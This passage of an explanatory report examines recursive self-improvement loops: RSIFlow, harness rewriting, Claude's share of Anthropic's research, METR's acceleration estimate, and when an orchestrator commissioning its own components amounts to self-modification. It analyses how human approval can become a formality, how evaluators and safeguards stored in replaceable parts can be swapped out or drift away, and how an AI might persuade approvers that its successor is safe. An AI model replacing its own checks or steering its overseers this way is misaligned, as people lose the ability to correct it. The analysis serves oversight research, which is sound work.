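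A separate experiment suggests that a good harness and ordinary retraining produce much of the gain. The researchers fine-tuned the original small model once, using harnesses with the same kinds of checks for complete programs and receipts. The fine-tuned model averaged 46.3% across the six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reached 48.1%, but collecting its training data took at least 4.5 times as many tokens.

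### A retraining run accepted for one extra success

The published example of a complete run uses the smaller model. Where the paper gives the figures, the training column shows how many of the 600 tasks the Task-Agent solved before and after each change.

| Round | Change | Training successes | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | – | 37.5% |
| 1 | Harness: check for complete programs | 106 → 148 | 32.2% |
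| 2 | Harness: require receipts for tool use | – | 38.0% |
| 3 | Model: train on 3,798 successful calls | 134 → 141 | 45.5% |
| 4 | Model: train on 5,397 successful calls | 159 → 160 | 47.1% |
| 5 | Artifacts: advise on one revision | – | 51.2% |

The paper reports a 19-point improvement, measured from the end of round 1. The improvement over the unmodified agent, whose score comes from another table, is 13.7 points. If the two tables are comparable, the first change lowered the Task-Agent's test score even though the agent solved 42 more training tasks. The acceptance rule could not have caught such a drop because it is based only on the training tasks.

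The rule also accepts very weak evidence. In round 4, the retrained model solved 23 tasks that its predecessor had failed, and failed 22 that its predecessor had solved. A change that reshuffled successes and failures at random would satisfy the rule about half the time, and the Meta-Agent gets two attempts. One extra success in 600 is no reason to think the retraining helped, although it may have, since the test average rose by 1.7 points.

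Five rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would continue. With more practice attempts allowed, scores levelled off on one tool-use benchmark but kept rising on the other. Late gains can also require many tokens. On HumanEval+, the fifth round added 8 points but used 161 million of the 253 million tokens the Meta-Agent used in the whole run. The researchers have not tested larger Task-Agents or a fourth kind of task.

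### Rewriting only the team's instructions

*Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) lets the improvement process change much less. It leaves the model and all the code alone and rewrites only a text that tells a coding agent how to organise a team of agents. The text describes each agent's role and instructions, what information the agents pass to one another, and the order in which they work.

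The coding agent does a task using the current text, and a second model judges whether the result is better than the previous one. A third model, the optimizer, then rewrites the text:

H⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = L(H⁽ⁱ⁾, D⁽ⁱ⁾)

H⁽ⁱ⁾ is the text after i revisions, D⁽ⁱ⁾ is the history of the judge's verdicts, and L is the optimizer, which doesn't see the judge's criteria. The loop stops when the share of tasks that improved falls below a threshold. L has no index because it stays the same in every round, whereas RSIFlow's Mₜ changes. The method is recursive only in that each text builds on the last.

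Lee and colleagues tested it on 30 machine-learning research projects that a language model invented from job advertisements in finance, robotics and pharmaceuticals. They gave the revised texts to Claude models at "high" reasoning effort and compared the results with those of the same models at higher settings.

- *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, after two revisions, won 20 of 30 comparisons with its own maximum setting.
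- *Claude Opus 4.7* lost to both higher settings with the initial text but beat both after one revision.
- *Claude Opus 4.8*, after two revisions, beat all three higher settings. One of these was "ultracode", which has a built-in ability to create sub-agents, and the revised text cost 60% less to run.

The saving applies only to the final run. Each text is written for one task, so getting the second revision requires running that task twice first. A run with the second revision costs 1.69 times as much as an ordinary run at high effort, while an ultracode run costs 4.15 times as much. If the two earlier runs cost about the same as the last, all three together cost about 5.1 times as much as an ordinary run, before paying for the judge and the optimizer. The same judging criteria guided the revisions and decided the final comparisons, so some of the wins may reflect the judges' particular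 preferences.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares methods on equal computing budgets. According to Lee and colleagues, it found that automatic changes to harnesses did not consistently beat simpler uses of the same computation, such as making several separate attempts or repeatedly refining one. *Dalek* (2026) adds that the changed harnesses gave limited benefits on unseen tasks. Lee and colleagues designed their method to need few runs to limit the computation it uses, but the savings they report do not show whether it beats the simpler approaches when those runs are included.

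The gains also levelled off after two to four revisions. Sonnet 4.6 with a revised text did not consistently match Opus 4.7 without one, so better organisation did not make up for the weaker model.

### Does a better orchestrator add anything?

Improving the orchestrator appears to help, though how much is uncertain. RSIFlow tests this most directly because it includes versions in which the Meta-Agent could not learn or could not choose what to change. These scores are for the smaller model.

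| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Untouched Task-Agent | 37.5% |
| Meta-Agent chooses freely but never learns | 45.5% |
| Meta-Agent learns but changes only the model | 42.4% |
| Meta-Agent learns but changes only artifacts | 45.2% |
| Meta-Agent learns but changes only the harness | 47.1% |
| Full RSIFlow | 51.2% |

When the Meta-Agent did not learn, the system's 13.7-point gain shrank by 5.7 points. The drop was largest in coding, at 10.6 points. Being able to choose among procedures also helped, since every version limited to one did worse than the full system. The table does not show how much the scores vary between runs.

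In another experiment, the researchers had five successive versions of the Meta-Agent each make one change to the same unmodified Task-Agent. The averages were 41.1%, 40.8%, 47.8%, 49.8% and 51.3%. The first and last versions both changed the harness, so the last one did better at the same kind of change. The last version's single change also brought the Task-Agent to about the level the full system had reached after five rounds.

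This is close to the standard that *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets for evidence of recursive gains, which is that successive inherited revisions should improve later adaptation in comparisons that match the starting systems, experience and budgets. The RSIFlow experiment used the same starting system each time, but the later versions had lessons from the same three kinds of task, including checks that had already worked. They may therefore have been reusing known fixes without getting better at finding new ones. Testing them on a new kind of task would help to distinguish these explanations. The hyperagents researchers ran such a test with olympiad mathematics and found that experienced meta agents made faster progress there.

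Jenny Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of their system in which the original meta agent made every change. For the robotics task, they measured how well a robot performed after training with rewards that the agent had designed. The full system scored 0.372, and the version with the fixed meta agent scored 0.213.

In *MetaSkill-Evolve*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with written skills. Five agents improve a skill by diagnosing a failure, finding relevant past cases, deciding how many edits to try, proposing them and carrying them out. Every two rounds, the same agents rewrite their own instructions. The model, Gemma 4 31B, stays frozen. The full system was more accurate than a simpler version that never revised these instructions, scoring 55.3% against 48.9% on OfficeQA (a test of working with documents), 45.3% against 37.2% on SealQA (a test of search) and 94.2%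 against 92.3% on ALFWorld (a simulated household).

The revised instructions may not account for all of these gains, because the simpler version also could not try several edits at once or borrow ideas from other lines of development. Some of the gains may also have been luck, since the full system scored 48.9% on OfficeQA, no better than the simpler version, when Wang and colleagues ran it for six rounds instead of five.

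How much an orchestrator gains from revising its methods also seems to depend on the model it runs on. *Dalek* describes STOP, an earlier system in which a program for improving code takes itself as input. STOP's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. In RSIFlow, HumanEval+ scores rose by 24.4 points between the first and fifth rounds when the Meta-Agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, by 11.6 with Claude Sonnet 5 and by 4.9 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. None of these orchestrators could retrain the model it ran on.

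## Claude in Anthropic's own research: a development loop directed by people

Unlike RSIFlow's orchestrator, Claude models at Anthropic help build their own replacements. They write most of the company's code, run experiments and sometimes design them, and each new model joins the work on the next. The laboratory as a whole rebuilds its own most important component, but it also did so when people did all the work. The relevant question here is therefore which decisions people still make.

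### From pasting code to setting goals

In June 2026, Anthropic described how the work had changed since the company began.

| Period | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Little or nothing | Write the code and documents |
| 2023–2025 | Chatbots write short pieces of code | Ask for code and paste it in |
| 2025–2026 | Agents write and edit code, sometimes whole files | Set tasks and check the results |
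| Mid-2026 | Agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents | Set goals, direct and review |
| Possible future | Agents build and train models themselves | Oversee and verify |

Anthropic compares the change to a career. New employees fix a button reported as broken. With more experience, they might investigate why the network slows down under heavy load, and choose their own method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next. Claude now does much of the middle kind of work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days. But Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

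On the five questions for a development loop, people set the main objective and Claude makes a growing share of the proposals. Judging is shared between engineers, who review Claude's code, and an automated Claude reviewer, which reads every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. Anthropic describes no role for Claude in approving releases or allocating computing power. Claude therefore does much of the work of a development service, while people keep the authority to commission it. The parts that can change include the next model's training code and the reviewer, which is itself a Claude model.

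### How much of the work Claude does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts lines that reached production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and other software, not people, generated some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders had already put the share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. According to Infobae, the company said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Some of the apparent rise since May may therefore come from a different way of counting.

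The amount of code has grown even faster. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 and, according to the filing, over 45 times as much in the third quarter. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Readers of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, discussed how to interpret an eightfold rise in engineers' code output. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs as much other work, such as meetings and planning, even instantaneous coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now produce more code for each hour of other work. One commenter suggested that teams test more product ideas because testing now takes little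 effort, but find good ones about as often as before.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The article calls this very unlikely.

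In September, Anthropic published a more direct measure of delegation, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the estimate would be inflated if they overrate AI's contribution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to hand over as the first 26% was, although a company would naturally hand over the easiest work first.

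### Experiments towards someone else's goal

Claude's most impressive research results come from projects in which people set the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its main models 52 times as fast.

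In a broader project, researchers studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They measured success on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people reached about 23% in a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

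Anthropic also tested how well Claude models make smaller decisions about what to do next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the best in April 2026.

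Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researchers went wrong, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than they do. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, though a Claude model was still the judge.

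### METR's estimate of the overall speed-up

Writing more code helps the loop only if it leads to better models sooner. The most thorough outside estimate of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

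The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's models had risen on this scale 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

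Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

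METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it considers this very uncertain. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old speed, that guess implies it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This rules out one alternative to effective recursion, as Duan and colleagues define it, but does not meet their test, because compute was still growing and successive models did not have comparable budgets.

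A twofold acceleration is much smaller than a 45-fold increase in code, or even a fourfold increase in what researchers think they produce. Part of the explanation is Amdahl's law, which Anthropic cites in describing its own bottlenecks. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With 60% of the work running ten times as fast, the whole process is only about 2.2 times as fast. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

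### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust, even though it matters more for the future of the loop than the current speed does.

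METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore know less about who commissions which work than about how quickly the work produces results.

The speed-up matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly caused by the automation of AI research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" it.

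In August the company had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so whether the company acts on its threshold depends partly on how its own staff choose to interpret the data.

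### TasteVal: ordering experiments from a coding agent

Choosing the next experiment is the part of laboratory work closest to commissioning, because it means deciding what work to order and allocating computing power to it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments across eight tasks, including choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist adversarial prompts.

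The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder always runs on Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers don't come from coding skill. The Researcher never sees the Coder's code or the data for the final test, and two monitoring models check the messages between the agents. Each attempt can use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours, within 120 hours of elapsed time.

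Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, many of them from leading AI organisations, to direct the same Coder under the same limits. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure is

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours of processor time to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

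The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the previous doubling took 14 months. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Newer models are therefore getting much faster at reaching a good result, but their best results are improving more gradually. The added speed is valuable to a laboratory because it can do more with the same computing power, but this is a narrower achievement than one might infer from the three-month figure.

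Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. RSIFlow had the same weakness when it accepted a retrained model because of one extra success in 600.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the more efficient attempts combined published methods, so on these tasks, at least, a model could beat human experts without having a new idea. The experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined existing methods, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% altered a published component.

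TasteVal's designers picked the problems, set the budgets and wrote the scoring programs, so it does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Its results apply to a Researcher that orders experiments for someone else's purpose.

### Approving work nobody has understood

People at Anthropic could keep all their formal powers and still stop being the ones who decide what to commission. Suppose an engineer in 2024 needed an hour to read everything a colleague produced in a day. At the reported growth in output, reading a day's work would have taken eight hours in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 in the third. Nobody can read that much in a day, so people have to sample, skim or rely on another system's assessment.

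Anthropic says that human review has already become a bottleneck, and that the automated reviewer helps to relieve it. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site, which Anthropic describes as mistakes its engineers had missed. The test is therefore a good reason to add an automated reviewer, but it is weaker evidence that Claude can replace people in checking code written by Claude, because the reviewer may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code.

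Outsiders can't easily tell when approval has become a formality. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks, and treats this as evidence that the code works. Claude's measured success rate on those tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a session counts as successful if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections, and corrections would also become rarer if engineers stopped looking closely. Claude does fix real crashes and bugs, so better work probably explains much of the trend, but the figures can't distinguish better work from less careful review.

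One employee told Anthropic that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". An engineer in that position can still withhold approval but has little basis for doing so. The same applies to a manager who approves a new model after reading a summary that the old model wrote.

### Handing over the choice of aims

People would also stop being the commissioners if they let Claude decide what to work on. Some of this already happens on a small scale when an engineer asks Claude to find out why training runs keep crashing and leaves it to choose the intermediate goals, much as the owners of the translation business left their orchestrator to decide which errors were serious. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue, so they might next ask Claude to rank them. If managers then funded whatever ranked highest, Claude would set most of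 the research agenda, even though people still approved every project.

How soon this would be attractive depends on how well Claude does work that has no clear measure of success. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on verifiable tasks from its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. On this view, a laboratory could automate nearly all its coding and experiments and still need people to decide what the work is for.

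Much of the evidence from Anthropic fits that view. Claude's clearest successes, such as the 52-fold speed-up, came with a fixed goal and a reliable score. TasteVal's results are more mixed. In one experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Hiding the scoring method roughly halved both, and the newer model kept its large lead. This suggests that models do worse when they can't see how they are scored, but not that the gap is growing. The sample was small, and neither drop was statistically significant. The tasks also still had a hidden score, whereas a decision about what a laboratory should work on next year has no score at all when someone makes it. Such a decision differs from these tests more than the tests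 differ from ordinary benchmarks.

Anthropic replies that most progress in AI research comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and rarely depends on brilliant choices. On this view, Claude could speed up development a great deal while people supply only the direction. Anthropic also suspects that research judgement is one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. The first point is well supported, since even the experts in TasteVal mostly recombined known methods. The second is a forecast, only modestly supported by the rise from 51% to 64% on selected research decisions.

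But a company could let Claude choose research aims before Claude can choose them well. If rivals save weeks by letting their models set the research agenda, a careful laboratory will be under pressure to do the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for laws to slow the whole industry down. Weak judgement about open-ended questions wouldn't make a company less likely to give Claude this control, but it would make doing so more harmful.

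## When commissioning components amounts to self-modification

A laboratory that let its models choose research aims would hand over one of the last decisions its people still make. In RSIFlow, by contrast, the researchers set the aim and the tests themselves but let the system install retrained components without asking anyone. Readers can compare such arrangements using the five questions for a development loop.

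### The cases side by side

The last row is the hypothetical translation business, in the version where the orchestrator may also order planners and tests.

| Case | Who sets the objective? | Who proposes changes? | Who judges? | Who authorises installation and spending? | What can change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Designers, until the machine proves another goal better | Proof searcher | Proof checker | Automatic after a proof | All the software |
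| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers | A fixed diagnosis model and the parent agent | Benchmark | Automatic, up to a set number of rounds | The agent's code |
| Hyperagents | Researchers | Meta agent | Benchmark | Automatic, up to a set number of rounds | Task agent and meta agent, but not their model |
| Drexler's services | Clients | Development services | Rival services and people | Left open | Any service |
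| AOrchestra | User | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, then the benchmark | Automatic, from fixed lists | Sub-agents, for one task |
| R²Orch | Researchers | Training program | Verifier | Automatic | Director, Proposer and skills |
| RSIFlow | Researchers | Meta-Agent | Scores on training tasks | Automatic, for five rounds | Task-Agent and the Meta-Agent's lessons |
| Anthropic | People | People and Claude | Engineers and a Claude reviewer | People | The next model, its training code and the reviewer |
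| Translation business | Owners in outline, orchestrator in detail | Orchestrator and supplier | The orchestrator's own test | Orchestrator | Translators, planner and test |

In most rows, nobody approves individual changes. People keep control by choosing the objective, the evaluator and the budget before the loop starts, and none of the experimental systems can replace the evaluator that makes the final decision. At Anthropic, by contrast, people continue to approve releases and allocate computing power while the work proceeds.

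The Darwin Gödel Machine and RSIFlow are controlled in similar ways, although the first looks like a program rewriting itself and the second like a manager retraining an employee. A system's appearance is therefore a poor guide to who controls it.

Researchers can also give a system control over its objective in stages. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an AI system called the Improver starts with a language model and a very simple harness. In one setting, it gets a named target and feedback on that target. In another, it gets only an area of capability and has to formulate the problem itself. In the most open setting, it also chooses the direction of improvement. The researchers measure the final gains separately and don't use those measurements to accept or reject changes along the way. Even in the most open setting, people outside the system can therefore find out what the Improver achieved, but only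 after the changes are in place.

### One state and one update rule

The state of a whole arrangement at round t can be written as

Sₜ = (Oₜ, Cₜ, Dₜ, Eₜ)

where O is the orchestrator, C the components, D the development services and E the evaluator. Each entry includes everything that determines how that part behaves, such as weights, prompts, stored lessons and permissions. One round of development turns Sₜ into

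Sₜ₊₁ = run(Sₜ, F, xₜ, hₜ)

F is whatever the loop cannot alter, so any fixed part belongs in F instead of S. The term xₜ is the information that arrives during the round, such as new contracts and customers' complaints, and hₜ is any decision by people outside. "Run" means only that computers execute the instructions they have.

People can direct the loop through F, by making choices in advance that the loop can't undo, or through h, by making choices as it runs. RSIFlow relied on F, and Anthropic relies much more on h. Zhou and colleagues' update rule also has an F, since the nine settings that describe a method stay the same between rounds.

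Now suppose the orchestrator may replace every part, including the evaluator and itself, and nobody outside decides anything. F shrinks to the hardware and h disappears:

Sₜ₊₁ = run(Sₜ, xₜ)

A self-modifying program p obeys the same rule:

pₜ₊₁ = run(pₜ, xₜ)

If someone copied the orchestrator, components, development services and evaluator into one program, p, the two equations would describe the same process. This holds even if a supplier's computers run some of the parts, or if each part edits only other parts. So commissioning amounts to self-modification when every part that determines later behaviour can change and no outside decision enters the process.

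This equivalence alone proves little, because a city also turns its present state into its next one, and nobody calls a city a self-modifying program. It matters here because S contains instructions that select the next instructions, and two familiar worries about self-modifying programs require only that. First, a safety test of S₀ provides little evidence about S₂₀ if S₁₉ was free to choose S₂₀. Second, a safeguard stored in S lasts only as long as each version of S keeps it. For example, if a rule against using customers' private data is part of the orchestrator's prompt, and the orchestrator can order a new prompt, the rule is no safer than it would be in a program that edits itself.

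Between the extremes, commissioning components is only partly equivalent to self-modification. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its agents' code but keeps the model and the benchmark fixed, in F, and people still reasonably call it self-modifying. Listing what a given loop has in F is more useful than arguing over whether the loop counts as self-modification.

### When approval drops out of the equation

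A person who approves changes adds h to the equation, but h doesn't necessarily matter. The orchestrator still decides if the manager of the translation business approves everything, so that h never varies, or simply follows the orchestrator's summary, so that h depends entirely on S. A manager who rejected one order in twenty at random would slow the business down slightly without giving it any direction.

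Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes how this could happen at a much larger scale. In October 2026 he joined a working group, at an event run by the nonprofit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group soon found that it had to define the term, including whether it applies when the AI does all the work but people supply hardware or approve each step. Conitzer worries that people may stop understanding the steps and approve them anyway because the AI argues they are safe. He compares them to a judge who has to decide whether to grant bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program about a familiar kind of decision, people will find it harder still to contradict a far more capable AI about its even more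 capable successor.

Supplying hardware gives less control than it appears to. The supplier's ability to stop or slow the loop is valuable, but it doesn't let the supplier decide what the loop builds with the hardware. An approver can influence what gets built, but only if they have information that didn't come from the orchestrator and sometimes refuse approval because of it.

### A self-modifying program need not have a lasting goal

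The old fears about self-modifying machines concern agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal and preserve it each time they rewrite themselves. The equations above don't include a goal, so even a program that changed its own code at random would satisfy them.

A Gödel machine keeps its goal because it judges each rewrite by that goal. A system of commissioned parts judges each candidate with whatever evaluator it has, which may measure something else. Suppose the owners of the translation business wrote 100 instructions into the first planner, and each new planner has a 95% chance of keeping each remaining instruction, because the evaluator doesn't check for most of them. After 20 replacements, about 36 instructions would remain, even though no part of the business was trying to remove any.

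Even an orchestrator with a definite goal could lose it by commissioning components. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with targeted goals. In its example, an AI that makes paperclips has to build and switch on another AI to gather more power. The paperclip maker then has the same problem as a human owner, since the AI it employs might pursue its own targeted goal at the expense of paperclips. This is the problem of trusting a successor, which work on tiling has not solved for realistic agents.

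Full commissioning authority therefore doesn't imply that an orchestrator will resist correction or accumulate resources. Evidence for those dangers has to come from elsewhere, such as a training objective with a long horizon. But the lack of a lasting goal doesn't make a system safe, because it can still do harm by drifting away from the purpose its owners chose it for.

### "The orchestrator's own code never changes"

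A developer might reply that an orchestrator cannot be modifying itself if its code and weights stay the same. Some researchers use the terms this way. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) denies that STOP, an early program that improves its own improver, achieves full recursive self-improvement, because the underlying language model stays the same. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, had a model write and repair skills for a robot, and they stress that the loop improved only the skills and left the model and its way of working unchanged during the run.

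The reply is right for that system. The skills got better, but they affected the author's next repair only as the text it was repairing. In other systems, behaviour can change a lot while the core stays fixed. The agent in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI* keeps the same model and skills, but it stores the results of past runs and revises its policy for when to use a skill. RSIFlow's Meta-Agent also kept its weights, and its last version improved the same Task-Agent far more than its first did.

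The extreme case is an orchestrator too simple to decide anything. Suppose the translation business runs on forty lines of code that nobody alters. Every month the code sends the records to a planner, passes the planner's order to a builder, gives the candidates to a tester and installs the one the tester ranks first. The owners chose the original planner, builder and tester, but the planner may order replacements for all three.

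1. The original planner is slow to spot faults, so it orders a better one. The original builder makes planner 2, and the original tester ranks it first.
2. Planner 2 notices that the tester misses errors in long contracts and orders a new tester. The old tester ranks the candidates for its own job, and tester 2 takes over.
3. Planner 2 orders a faster builder. Tester 2 picks builder 2.
4. Planner 2 orders planner 3, which builder 2 makes and tester 2 approves.

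| Decision | At the start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to order | Planner 1 | Planner 2 | Planner 2 | Planner 2 | Planner 3 |
| How to build it | Builder 1 | Builder 1 | Builder 1 | Builder 2 | Builder 2 |
| Which candidate wins | Tester 1 | Tester 1 | Tester 2 | Tester 2 | Tester 2 |

After three replacements, commissioned parts make all the decisions. After four, the business has a planner that none of the owners' original parts ordered, built or tested. The owners can still check that the forty lines match the original exactly, but the lines have become something like a computer's processor, which stays the same while the program it runs rewrites itself.

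A fixed part this small is plausible. Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could in its current environment. The AI did so from that single request, and when he asked it to improve the result, it tried and tested a range of changes. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so this was not self-improvement, but a sentence or two of instructions was enough to start a development process.

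The reply is much stronger if the forty lines contain real decisions. For example, they might test every new planner on 200 contracts that only the owners have seen, and reject any planner that makes more serious errors than the last. That rule would still apply after a thousand replacements. An orchestrator of this kind can be judged by what its fixed code would still prevent if every replaceable part were the worst one the system would accept, and by that test the original forty lines would prevent nothing.

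### Orchestrator, pool of services or organisation

The "self" in this system could be the forty-line orchestrator, which never changes; the pool of services around it, which changes completely; or the company that owns it, which carries on under the same name.

If only the orchestrator is treated as the self, the business in the example would wrongly count as unmodified after losing every part that made a decision. Treating the whole organisation as the self is too broad, because every company that trains its staff and buys better software would then be self-modifying, including Anthropic in the years when people wrote all its code.

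The wide boundary is still the right one for some purposes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers, and does not require one AI to rewrite itself. It says that any description of such a process should specify where and how much people are involved. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, likewise treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system that includes people.

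In Burtsev's model, whether improvement is self-amplifying can also depend on where one draws the system's boundary. He assigns each laboratory a *reproduction number*, which is above 1 if a small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles and below 1 if its effects die away. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a number of 0.7 and pass improvements to each other with a strength of 0.5. Someone who studied either laboratory separately would conclude that improvements die away, but the pair has a combined number of 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 and is self-amplifying.

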